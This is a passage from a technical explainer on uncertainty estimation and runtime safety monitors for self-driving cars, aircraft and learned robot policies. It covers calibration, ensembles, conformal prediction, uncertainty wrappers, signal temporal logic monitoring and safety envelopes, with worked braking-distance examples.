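Roschewitz and colleagues looked for remedies by training 420 image classifiers on eight tasks with real changes between training and testing, such as new hospital scanners or new locations. For a single network, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the calibration data. Improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it in familiar ones, which could lead a vehicle to raise more needless alarms on ordinary days.

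Recalibration cannot restore lost accuracy. In an experiment described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), rescaling a detector's scores improved its calibration on street scenes with added fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects.

### Disagreement as a warning

Other methods look for signs that the current output is unreliable, and what they can detect depends on the source of the uncertainty. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which is greatest where the network has seen no data. A stopped vehicle 80 metres away covers so few pixels that several distances fit the same image. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training images would not remove it, though a sharper camera might. If the vehicle is of a kind missing from the training set, the uncertainty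 is epistemic, and adding images of that kind would help.

A network can learn to estimate noise by producing a second output that estimates the typical size of its error on similar images. But it learns this from the training data too, so this estimate is least trustworthy on unfamiliar images.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan et al.) describes the deep ensemble, the best-known method for estimating uncertainty caused by a lack of training data. Developers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The networks tend to give similar answers on images like those in the training data, but their answers can differ more on unfamiliar images. If five networks estimate the gap at 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 metres, the car has some reason to trust the average of 30. If they estimate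 19, 25, 30, 36 and 40 metres, the average is the same, but the car should not rely on it.

Agreement among the five networks is weaker evidence that an output is reliable than disagreement is that it is unreliable, because all five learned from the same images. They could all overestimate the gap by the same amount when shown the unusually small car discussed earlier.

Five networks also take about five times the computation of one. Dropout sampling uses a single trained network instead. It switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, computes the output, and repeats this with other selections to see how much the output varies. This still requires running the network many times per image, and the variation may be too small because it comes from a single trained network.

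Test results for ensembles and dropout sampling are mixed. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration in both familiar and changed conditions, whichever other method they used. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2023) reports that one larger network can match these benefits. *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection* reports that, in changed conditions, ensembles and dropout sampling gave worse uncertainty estimates than the unmodified detector and ran at lower frame rates. A developer would therefore have to test an ensemble on the intended task before adopting it.

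Comparing successive outputs takes less computation. If a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s and produces an estimate of the gap every tenth of a second, the gap should shrink by 1.5 metres per frame. If the estimate rises from 30 to 36 metres between two frames, at least one of those estimates is wrong. The check misses a constant error, because an estimate that is always 15 metres too long also shrinks by 1.5 metres per frame. An estimate that is always 50 per cent too long shrinks by 2.25 metres per frame, which doesn't match the car's speed. But a vehicle reversing towards the car at 7.5 m/s would produce the same figures, so the check works only if the car knows that the vehicle ahead is stationary.

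Comparing the camera's distance estimate with the radar's can expose a constant error. A difference of 15 metres shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but not which one. The two can also agree and both be wrong, for example if both sensors measured the distance to a vehicle in the next lane.

### A range with a guarantee

None of these methods limits how often the estimate will be badly wrong. Conformal prediction does, under the assumption of exchangeability. It uses the same reasoning as the conformal anomaly detector, but its scores are the network's errors on held-out data instead of measures of how odd each image looks. The developers run the distance network on n images with known gaps, list the absolute errors from smallest to largest, and take the k-th, where

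- k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and α is the share of failures they will accept. The range is the network's estimate plus or minus that error. *PUNCC*, a software library for conformal prediction, uses the same rule in the form of a quantile, (1 − α)(1 + 1/n).

With 99 held-out errors and a target of 90 per cent, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. Since the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error. If that held-out error is 2 metres, the camera's estimate is within 2 metres of the true gap at least 90 per cent of the time on average. For an estimate of 30 metres, the range is 28 to 32 metres, and a less accurate network would have a wider range.

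Only overestimates of the gap are dangerous when braking, so the developers could instead list the signed errors (estimate minus true gap) and take the 90th smallest. Subtracting that error from the current estimate gives a lower limit on the gap, with the same 90 per cent guarantee.

Higher targets need more data. With 99 errors, the rule can meet a target of at most 99 per cent, and only by using the largest error. A target of 99.9 per cent needs at least 999 errors. The coverage is also only an average over possible held-out sets, like the anomaly detector's false-alarm rate. With 99 independent errors and a 90 per cent target, the true coverage varies from one held-out set to another with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses this limitation.

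### Traffic signs and runways

A classifier's equivalent of a range is a set of labels. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, used such sets to decide when a machine should accept its network's answer. For their traffic-sign test, they trained a network on pairs of images to reduce each image to 128 numbers, which are similar for signs of the same kind and dissimilar for signs of different kinds. For each candidate label, one version of the monitor divides the image's distance from the centre of that label's training images by its distance from the nearest other centre. It converts this score to a p-value using the calibration images and keeps every label whose p-value exceeds the error target.

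If one candidate label remains, the monitor accepts it. If several remain, it rejects the input and raises an alarm. If none remains, no label is plausible, perhaps because the input is unlike anything in the training data. A stricter error target leads to more rejections because it leaves more candidates. For one picture of a 60 km/h sign, a target of 0.1 per cent left 50, 60 and 80 km/h, a target of 0.4 per cent left 50 and 60, and a target of 0.6 per cent left only 60.

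Boursinos and Koutsoukos compared their specially trained network with an ordinary classifier, and the distance to each label's centre with a count of the labels of the 40 nearest training images. With a 1 per cent error target on 43 kinds of sign, the results were:

| Network and score | Right sign not in set | Several signs in set | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs, nearest centre | 1.2% | 8.7% | 0.6 ms | 38 MB |
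| Trained on pairs, 40 nearest images | 0.9% | 7.4% | 0.5 ms | 70 MB |
| Ordinary classifier, nearest centre | 0.9% | 71.8% | 0.7 ms | 38 MB |
| Ordinary classifier, 40 nearest images | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6 ms | 70 MB |

All four error rates are close to the target, as the theory predicts, but the rejection rates are very different. Training on pairs made the compact centre-based score usable. However, the ordinary classifier with the 40 nearest images rejected almost nothing and was just as fast, so training on pairs seems worthwhile here only if memory is very limited.

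Boursinos and Koutsoukos drew their test and calibration images from the same collection and did not test changed conditions. The collection contains sequences of pictures taken as a car approaches a single sign. If pictures from one sequence ended up in both sets, the test was easier than a drive past new signs would be.

The error target also applies to all inputs, not just those the monitor accepts. In a test with a wall-following robot, one version of the monitor had a 2 per cent target and left out the right command for 1 per cent of inputs, but it rejected 71 per cent of inputs. If all the errors were among the remaining 29 per cent, the error rate among accepted inputs would be about 3.5 per cent.

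*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to the bounding boxes that an aircraft landing system draws around runways. The system finds the runway in a camera image, crops the image to the box, locates the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's position from them. If the box cuts off a corner, the later steps may fail. Ordinary detectors draw boxes that overlap the runway very well but seldom contain all of it.

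Zouzou and colleagues decided how much to enlarge the boxes by measuring how far each of the four sides fell short of the true edge on calibration images. They accepted a total failure rate of 30 per cent and divided it equally, so that each side could fail 7.5 per cent of the time. The total could not exceed 30 per cent even if the four sides never failed on the same image. Because some failures did overlap, the boxes beat the 70 per cent target and contained the whole runway in 74 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a fraction of the box's size. The average margin was between 7 and 12 pixels per side.

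Zouzou and colleagues also adapted a standard accuracy measure so that a box counts as correct only if it contains the whole runway. Enlarging the boxes raised one detector's score on this measure from 0.77 to 56.86 out of 100, but lowered its score on the standard measure from 96.88 to 92.67.

A small margin corrected a defect that the ordinary measure had not shown. But the box cuts off part of the runway in nearly one case in four, which is far too often for a landing system. With the same method, a 99.9 per cent target would allow each side of the box to fail only 0.025 per cent of the time. That requires at least 3,999 calibration runways, more than the 2,315 images in the entire test set. The guarantee also doesn't cover runways that the detector misses, because there is no box to enlarge.

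### What the average hides

Suppose the 2-metre range contains the true gap in 95 per cent of daytime images but only 50 per cent of night images, and that daytime images are eight times as common. Of 900 images, the range fails on 40 of the 800 taken by day and 50 of the 100 taken at night, so its overall coverage is 90 per cent, as promised. The guarantee holds, but for someone who drives only at night the range is wrong half the time.

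Failures can cluster in time as well. When a vehicle approaches a stopped vehicle, a failure rate of 10 per cent could mean one bad frame in ten on every approach, which the next frames would probably correct. It could also mean that every frame is bad on one approach in ten.

Coverage that holds separately for each kind of situation is called conditional coverage. The developers could achieve it for day and night by collecting 99 errors for each and calculating two ranges. The night range might be 6 metres instead of 2, which would at least reflect the network's performance at night. But night images may show wet or dry conditions and near or distant obstacles, and each further division needs its own held-out errors. Without stronger assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90 per cent coverage for every image and still give useful ranges. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction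 widen the range after failures, but they need the true answer soon after each prediction.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, divide the data by situation from the start. Kläs and Sembach introduced the uncertainty wrapper, software that surrounds a network and estimates the probability that the network's current output is wrong. It uses information about the circumstances, such as rain, darkness, motion blur or a steamed-up lens, rather than the network's inner workings.

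A decision tree sorts calibration images by these circumstances, using simple questions such as whether the rain is heavy. Each end point, called a leaf, collects images taken in similar conditions, and the developers count the network's errors on them. The wrapper uses an upper limit on the error rate rather than the observed rate, chosen so that the true rate is below it with, say, 99.9 per cent confidence. If a leaf holds 200 images and no errors, the limit is about 3.4 per cent, because a network with that error rate would get 200 independent images right only about once in a thousand attempts. Engineers can read the tree and check that its questions make sense. But slightly more rain can move an image to another leaf and change the estimate abruptly, a problem that *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses.

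A separate part of the wrapper checks whether the vehicle is within the network's intended scope, for example by comparing its GPS position with the borders of Germany. In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, Kläs and Jöckel give the example of a network that recognises a 50 km/h sign. The wrapper's upper limit on the chance of error is 0.2, 1.7 or 100 per cent, depending on the situation, and is stated with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.99 per cent.

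Groß, Kläs and colleagues extended the method to series of images in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023). They added simulated rain, haze, dirt and other defects to 1,307 series of German traffic sign images, with settings based on weather records and street locations. The network mislabelled 7.89 per cent of individual images in series of ten. Using the most frequent label so far in each series reduced the average error rate to 5.57 per cent, and the error rate at the tenth image was 3.69 per cent.

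The improvement is far smaller than it would be if the errors were independent, because dirt on the lens or a dark street affects all ten images, so the network tends to repeat the same mistake. Multiplying ten error probabilities of 8 per cent would give a combined error probability of about one in 93 billion. Groß and colleagues found that multiplying the probabilities in this way produced severe overconfidence.

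Groß and colleagues' extended wrapper uses features of the whole image series rather than a single image, such as the share of earlier labels that agree with the current choice. For 65.9 per cent of cases, it put the chance of error below 0.72 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. Its Brier score was 0.036, compared with 0.066 for the original wrapper on single images. However, all the test images were within the network's intended scope, so the experiment did not test the scope check. Such upper limits on the chance of error also assume independent cases, but the calibration images came from only 392 original series, each reused under 28 simulated settings.

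*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) found that an uncertainty wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single outputs, and that combining it with conformal prediction gave prediction sets with better conditional coverage than either method alone. The combination still can't adjust for a circumstance that nobody thought to record. If the wrapper's decision tree doesn't split on the size of the vehicle ahead, an unusually small car goes into the same leaf as all the others.

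### Reliable outputs and unsafe manoeuvres

Even a perfectly calibrated range does not show whether the car is safe. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) points out that work on perception uncertainty generally does not establish whether resolving a given uncertainty would change the vehicle's plan. The braking car needs about 19 metres to stop from 15 m/s. Ranges of 78 to 82 metres and 18 to 22 metres are equally wide, but only the second makes it unclear whether the car can stop in time. In simulated driving, *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) likewise found that errors reduced safety less when the other road user was farther away.

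The output may also be correct but come too late. Suppose the van ahead of a car changes lanes and reveals a stopped vehicle 17 metres away. The camera network estimates 17 metres, the radar reading matches, and the conformal range is narrow and contains the true distance. The car brakes at once and still hits the vehicle at about 4.6 m/s. It had been following the van too closely for its speed, which no check on the distance estimate would have caught.

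## How can a monitor predict that the whole system is about to become unsafe?

To predict a crash like the one behind the van, a monitor needs a forecast of the vehicle's motion, a precise definition of "unsafe", and an allowance for errors in the forecast.

### Turning a property into a margin

Researchers often write the safety property in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The simplest statements compare a quantity with a limit, such as "the gap is more than 1.5 metres". Words such as "and", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these into longer formulas, and the last three come with a time interval. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses such a formula for a self-driving car. Whenever the car strays too far from the centre of its lane, it must return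 within five seconds and then stay near the centre for another five.

Every STL formula has a robustness value, ρ, which is the margin by which the formula holds. If ρ is positive, the property holds, and if it is negative, the system violates the property. The value follows from a few rules:

- gap more than 1.5 m: ρ = gap − 1.5
- not A: ρ = −(margin of A)
- A and B: ρ = the smaller of the two margins
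- always A: ρ = the smallest margin of A during the interval
- eventually A: ρ = the largest margin of A during the interval

Suppose a car must stay at least 1.5 metres from every obstacle, and its monitor forecasts distances of 4.2, 3.1, 2.4, 2.0 and 2.6 metres over the next five time steps. The margins are 2.7, 1.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 1.1 metres. The property is an "always" statement, so its robustness value is the smallest margin, 0.5 metres. If the forecast were exact, the car would be safe. But if such forecasts can overestimate the distance by 0.7 metres, the true margin may be as low as −0.2 metres, and the monitor should raise an alarm.

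### How large should the allowance be?

The alarm in this example depends on the 0.7-metre allowance. Conformal prediction can supply that number as it supplied a range for the camera's distance estimate, this time using errors in the forecast margin. Lindemann and colleagues run a trajectory predictor, a neural network trained on recorded motion, on further recorded trajectories. For each one, they subtract the actual margin from the predicted margin, so a positive result means the forecast was too optimistic. They sort the results and choose the allowance according to the failure rate they will accept, called δ. The monitor raises no alarm if the predicted margin is larger than the allowance.

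Each trajectory counts as one data point here, so the similarity between neighbouring moments of a drive does no harm. That similarity undermined the guarantees for detectors that score single frames. However, developers have to collect many complete trajectories.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They accepted a failure rate of 5 per cent and used 5,680 trajectories to set the allowance. The forecast error was within the allowance in 96 of 100 test flights, and the aircraft never broke the limit in a flight that the monitor had judged safe. They also tested two learned controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane, with only 200 trajectories for each. The forecast error was within the allowance in 95 of 100 runs with each controller. In one of the 200 runs, the car left the permitted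 part of the lane although the monitor had raised no alarm.

This direct method gives a single number for the whole formula. An indirect method puts a range around the predicted state at each future step and calculates the worst margin within those ranges, so engineers can see which part of a formula is at risk, and when. All the ranges have to hold at once, so for the F-16's 200 steps, Lindemann and colleagues divided the 5 per cent by 200, which requires at least 3,999 trajectories. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) instead divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step and keep only the largest result from each trajectory. This gives each trajectory one score, so the 5 per cent need not be divided, and 19 trajectories are enough for a finite allowance.

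The guarantee limits the share of all runs in which the monitor gives no warning and the property then fails, but not the share of violations that the monitor misses. If 3 per cent of flights would break the altitude limit, a monitor that missed all of them would still satisfy a 5 per cent guarantee. For rare dangers, the accepted failure rate therefore has to be well below the rate of the danger, which requires far more trajectories.

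### Conditions that differ from the recordings

The method also assumes that the vehicle on the road behaves like the one in the recordings. Zhao and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the two distributions differ by up to a stated amount, ε. One of the measures they use is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most ε, the monitor can compensate by setting its allowance to the error at position 1 − δ + ε in the sorted list instead of 1 − δ, apart from a small correction for the number of trajectories.

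The aircraft example made the altitude noisier than in the recordings, with a standard deviation of 3.5 feet instead of 3. With δ at 20 per cent and ε at 14.2 per cent, the robust allowance came from the 94th percentile of past errors instead of the 80th. It met the 80 per cent target, but the ordinary allowance fell short.

The correction works only if ε is smaller than δ. If conditions may differ by 10 per cent, up to 10 per cent of runs may have errors larger than any in the recordings, and no finite allowance can guarantee a failure rate of 10 per cent or less. The number of trajectories needed also rises steeply as ε approaches δ. When δ is 10 per cent, 9 trajectories are needed for no shift, 49 for a shift of 8 per cent and 999 for a shift of 9.9 per cent.

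A small physical change can also produce a shift of 10 per cent. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a box that started somewhere in a square 20 centimetres wide. They then shifted the square by one centimetre along both axes. Almost 10 per cent of the new square lies outside the old one, so the distributions of starting positions differ by nearly 10 per cent in total variation. The forecast errors may differ by less, since a centimetre may hardly affect them. Zhao and colleagues checked this by comparing 800 trajectories from each condition, but a car that drives into unexpected weather has no such sample from the new conditions.

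### An allowance that adapts

Lin and colleagues, whose cart-and-pole experiment separated anomaly from danger, built a monitor that needs no limit on the shift. It uses adaptive conformal prediction, a method by Gibbs and Candès that adjusts the allowance while the system runs. After each step, the monitor changes its working failure rate as follows:

- δ(next) = δ(now) + γ × (δ(target) − e)

Here e is 1 if the latest forecast error exceeded the allowance and 0 if it did not, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. Lin and colleagues chose a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each miss (e = 1) therefore lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the allowance more cautious, and each success (e = 0) raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes offset one miss, so the method steers towards one miss in ten.

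Their monitor looks five steps back and five steps ahead. It repeats this cycle at every step:

1. Choose the trajectory predictor whose training data best match the last five states (position, speed and heading).
2. Predict the next five states and calculate the predicted margin.
3. Calculate the actual margin over the last five steps and subtract it from the margin predicted for them five steps ago.
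4. Add this error to the list of past errors, and take the allowance from the list at the working failure rate.
5. Check whether the error exceeds the allowance, and update the working failure rate.
6. If the error is larger than a fixed limit, save the trajectory for retraining.
7. Raise an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than the allowance.

If the predictor is poor in new conditions, the allowance grows until the monitor raises alarms almost all the time. To prevent this, an algorithm sorts the saved trajectories into groups of similar ones, and the developers train a new version of the predictor on each group. They keep the old predictors because a retrained one can do worse in conditions the old one handled well. In one test, the retrained predictor did better than the original at the corners of a course but worse on the straights, so the monitor had to switch between the two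 predictors.

### Two simulated cars

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars with learned steering. The first was a small-scale racing car in a square corridor 1.5 metres wide. It steered using 21 lidar rays (laser beams that measure distance) and had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers removed some of the rays or added noise to the measurements. The second car drove on a two-lane track and had to stay at least 5.4 metres from other cars. Its controller had trained with one other car on the track, and the tests added as many as four more.

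The table gives the results for the most severe conditions of each type. "Forecast only" means that the monitor used no allowance.

| Condition | Measure | Forecast only | Conformal | Adaptive | Adaptive with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar rays missing | Recall | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| | Precision | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Strong lidar noise | Recall | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
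| | Precision | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Five other cars | Recall | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| | Precision | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

With lidar noise or five other cars, the adaptive allowance raised recall but caused more false alarms, and retraining removed some of them. With five rays missing, the adaptive allowance did not improve recall over the ordinary one. Retraining raised recall from 0.56 to 0.94 but lowered precision from 0.92 to 0.76. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower precision to the small number of very bad forecasts in this condition, which left less data for retraining. The average error in predicted position fell from 0.103 to 0.081, still well above the 0.052 in ordinary runs.

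Retraining also made the alarms come earlier. With five rays missing, the average lead time before a violation rose from 3.1 steps to 4.75, where the maximum possible was five.

The developers achieved these gains by retraining the predictor separately for each condition, using trajectories from that condition, so the gains don't apply the first time a car encounters it. Without that retraining, the monitor's recall is 0.56 when the car loses five lidar rays, and it misses nearly half the violations. In the other two conditions, recall is 0.96 and 0.97, but 39 and 46 per cent of alarms are false.

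Lin and colleagues also measured how far conditions had shifted. Even in ordinary runs, the forecast errors differed from those in the calibration data by 14 per cent for the first car and 16 per cent for the second, and with five other cars they differed by 45 per cent. All three shifts exceed the 10 per cent failure rate they wanted, so Zhao and colleagues' guarantee could not apply. When they tried the robust allowance anyway, it covered only 41 per cent of errors in the first car's ordinary runs, while the ordinary conformal allowance covered 92 per cent. A robust allowance can't be smaller than an ordinary one calculated from the same errors, so the gap probably comes from some detail of the set-up. I would put more weight on the measured shifts.

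### What a long-run average permits

The adaptive guarantee holds for any shift, but it concerns an average over time. For a run of T steps, the share of forecast errors within the allowance is at least

- 1 − δ − (δ + γ) ÷ (T × γ)

For T = 200, the longest run of the first car, the bound is 1 − 0.1 − 0.105 = 0.795, which permits 41 misses in 200 steps, about twice the target of 20. The bound rises to almost 0.9 for 10,000 steps, but a crash happens in far fewer steps.

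The misses can also come one after another. If the first 160 forecasts are good, each one raises the working failure rate by 0.0005, from 0.10 to 0.18, so the monitor becomes less cautious the longer nothing goes wrong. If the car then drifts further from its predicted path, each error may be larger than all the earlier ones. It takes 40 misses in a row to bring the working rate to zero, and by then the run is over. The average miss rate is within the guarantee, but the monitor's allowance was too small at every step of the approach to the crash. Lin and colleagues' results contain sudden drops where driving is difficult, such as at sharp corners.

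A larger γ would shorten such a streak but make the allowance swing widely after every miss. The five-step delay would remain whatever the value of γ, because the monitor cannot score a forecast until the forecast period has ended. If a violation is less than five steps away, feedback on the current forecast will arrive only after the violation.

Good coverage does not ensure good recall, because coverage counts every step equally and most steps are far from a wall. With five rays missing, the ordinary conformal allowance covered 88 per cent of errors, close to its target, but the monitor caught only 56 per cent of violations. With strong noise, the allowance covered only 72 per cent of errors, yet the monitor caught 90 per cent of violations.

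Lin and colleagues assume error-free information, but the braking car would have to measure the actual gap with a sensor. If it used the same camera network that supplied the forecast, and that network always overestimated the gap by 15 metres, the predicted and measured margins would both be 15 metres too large. The difference between them would therefore be close to zero, and the allowance would shrink.

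### When the true state is hidden

Another kind of monitor treats the system's true state as unknown. It uses a hidden Markov model, which lists the possible states, the probability of moving from each state to every other state, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. From the readings so far, the monitor calculates how likely each state is now, and then the probability of a violation within a set number of steps.

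Developers rarely know the exact transition probabilities. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval and reports the highest risk consistent with those intervals. Suppose a plane is about to land while a vehicle waits beside the runway. In each time step, the vehicle stays where it is with probability 0.5, drives away with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, or drives onto the runway with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The plane's camera can detect movement but not its direction. If the camera detects movement, the vehicle can't have stayed where it was, so the probability that it is on the runway is between 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the monitor reports 0.6.

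Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from simulated runs. These start almost as wide as possible and narrow as the runs show how often each transition occurs. Rare situations contribute little data, so their intervals stay wide and the monitor reports a high risk there. To make learning more efficient, the developers compare the highest and lowest risk for a sample of sensor records. When the two are far apart, they run more simulations of similar situations.

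The monitors were tested on a plane landing while vehicles cross the runway, on two robots that must avoid each other, and on a game of snakes and ladders. The underlying models were known, so the ideal risk estimate could be calculated for comparison. In one robot test, a monitor that learned a single value for each probability underestimated the risk for almost half the sensor records, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. In a model built to contain very unlikely situations, the single-value monitor rated some high-risk cases as low risk. The interval monitor was also more accurate than two monitors that learned to estimate risk directly from sensor records.

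This caution depends on a correct list of states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables in the snakes-and-ladders game, the interval monitor also underestimated some risks. Monitoring also becomes harder as the number of states grows. For a robot model with 2,161 states, the monitor took 20 milliseconds to produce an estimate, which is fast enough for many vehicles. With 10,760 states, none of the monitors came close to the ideal estimates, and a test with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. A model of a braking car would have 10,000 states with 100 values for the gap, 20 for the speed and 5 for the position in the lane, even without a second vehicle or the weather.

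### Robots without a safety formula

Both approaches need a property that someone can write down. That is hard for a robot that folds towels, because nobody has a formula for when it is about to drop one. The newest robots follow a learned policy, a network that turns camera images directly into movements. Some of these policies are vision-language-action models, which also take written instructions and can attempt many tasks. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent at new ones. Researchers have therefore built detectors that predict whether the robot will fail at its task. Task failure is not the same as danger (a badly folded towel is harmless), but it is what the available data record.

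One approach learns only from successful runs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that even a simple task, putting a square on a peg, can fail in many ways. The square may slip out of the gripper early or late, land at a tilt, or never leave the table. Their detector, FAIL-Detect, scores how much current observations differ from those in successful runs and compares the score with a threshold that changes during the task, because some stages naturally vary more than others. This is a form of anomaly detection, so it shares the weakness that unfamiliar conditions don't always lead to failure. In one experiment, the robot started with a crumpled towel, which was absent from its training data, and it usually failed but could still succeed.

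*SAFE* instead learns from both successes and failures. A small network computes a failure score from the robot model's internal values, adding less than a millisecond to each decision. In simulation, on tasks not used in training, a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the best alternative. This is well above chance, but any threshold would still leave many errors.

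Both detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction on successful runs, so the guarantee limits false alarms during those runs but, as with the anomaly detectors, does not limit missed failures. *SAFE* sets its threshold on familiar tasks, so even the false-alarm guarantee may not hold on new ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors and thresholds more robust by also training and calibrating on deliberately altered versions of the robot's situation.

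Other detectors look for particular kinds of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which is designed to detect failures as they occur rather than predict them. One part of Sentinel checks whether the robot's planned movements change erratically from one moment to the next. The other uses a model that interprets images and text to judge whether the robot is making progress, since a robot can smoothly repeat a useless movement.

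### Prediction or a clock?

High scores on tests of these detectors may be weak evidence that they can predict failure. In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out, so long runs are mostly failures. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared published detectors with a clock that used no sensors and raised an alarm after a certain number of steps.

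On a simulated task called PushT, the clock caught every failure and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of successful runs. FIPER, a detector that combines unusual observations with uncertainty about the robot's next movements, caught 98 per cent of failures but raised false alarms on 56 per cent of successful runs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, was 0.97 for the clock and 0.71 for FIPER. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks.

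To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new episodes with another robot model. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, when all episodes were the same length, but rose to 0.965 when successful episodes ended as soon as the robot succeeded.

A fairer comparison uses only runs that are still going at a given moment, since the clock can't distinguish between them. A quarter of the way through the longest run, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data. On one measure that rewards early alarms, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER. So the detectors detect some signs of failure, but less than their headline scores suggest. Li and colleagues then tested how much camera images improve a monitor that already uses the robot's position and movements. The improvement was 0.0035 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and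 1 is perfect, well below the 0.02 they had set in advance as useful.

Many alarms also come after the failure has begun. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), 29 to 38 per cent of one monitor's alarms on two sets of tasks came before the failure started, compared with 7 to 21 per cent of another monitor's alarms. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores detectors at each moment of a run as well as once per run, which reveals such delays.

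Whether an early alarm helps depends on what the robot can still do. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis et al., 2026) returned a simulator to saved moments of failed runs and tried different responses from each. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a moment from which the robot had at least an even chance of success if it carried on. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which it paused, released the object if necessary and drew back its arm, the number rose to 34. An earlier alarm would probably not have saved the other 32 with either response, although the estimates were deliberately cautious.

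The robot can also stop and start again, which saves time if the attempt would have failed but wastes time if the alarm is false. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would save time only if it raised false alarms in fewer than about 2 to 3.3 per cent of successful runs. Their calculation counts only the time lost to delays and resets. If a failure could injure someone, a much higher rate of false alarms might be acceptable.

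## What is a safety envelope, and when does it hold?

A safety envelope is the set of states from which some available action can still keep the system safe, under stated assumptions about its sensors, motion and surroundings. A car's engineers have to work out this set in advance because a car on the road, unlike a simulated robot, cannot retry after a failure.

The monitors in the previous section forecast what the current controller will do, whereas an envelope depends on what a controller could do, so the two can give different results. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s, 60 metres from a stopped vehicle that its camera network has not detected. A correct forecast includes a crash, yet the car is well inside its envelope, because braking at any time in the next two seconds would prevent it. At 25 metres, a one-second forecast includes no collision, since the car covers at most 15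 metres in that time, but the car is already outside its envelope, because with a normal reaction delay it can no longer stop in time.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping robots safe, give a formal definition. The next state of the system is f(x, u, d), where x is the current state, u is the command and d is a disturbance, such as wind, worn brakes or an error in the model. A set of states is an envelope if it meets two conditions:

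- no state in the set is a failure
- for every state x in the set, some command u keeps f(x, u, d) in the set for every disturbance d in the assumed range

The second condition ensures that if the next state is in the set, a safe command will exist there too, so checking one step ahead covers all later steps.

A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies both conditions, so finding some envelope is easy. Engineers want the largest one, because a small envelope makes a machine overly cautious. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype driverless cars that stopped trying to merge into moderately busy traffic and took the exit instead.

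A safety filter is software that uses an envelope to check commands. It passes on any command that keeps the next state inside the envelope and changes the others. The main controller can then be an unverified neural network, because the guarantee does not depend on the controller.

### Stopping distance

For the braking car, the envelope follows from school physics. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s²:

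- distance during the delay: 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m
- distance while braking: 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 18.75 m
- total: 26.25 m

The earlier figure of about 19 metres did not include the delay. With the delay included, the total is 13.3 metres at 10 m/s and 43.3 metres at 20 m/s, so any fixed minimum gap would be too short at high speed or needlessly long in slow traffic.

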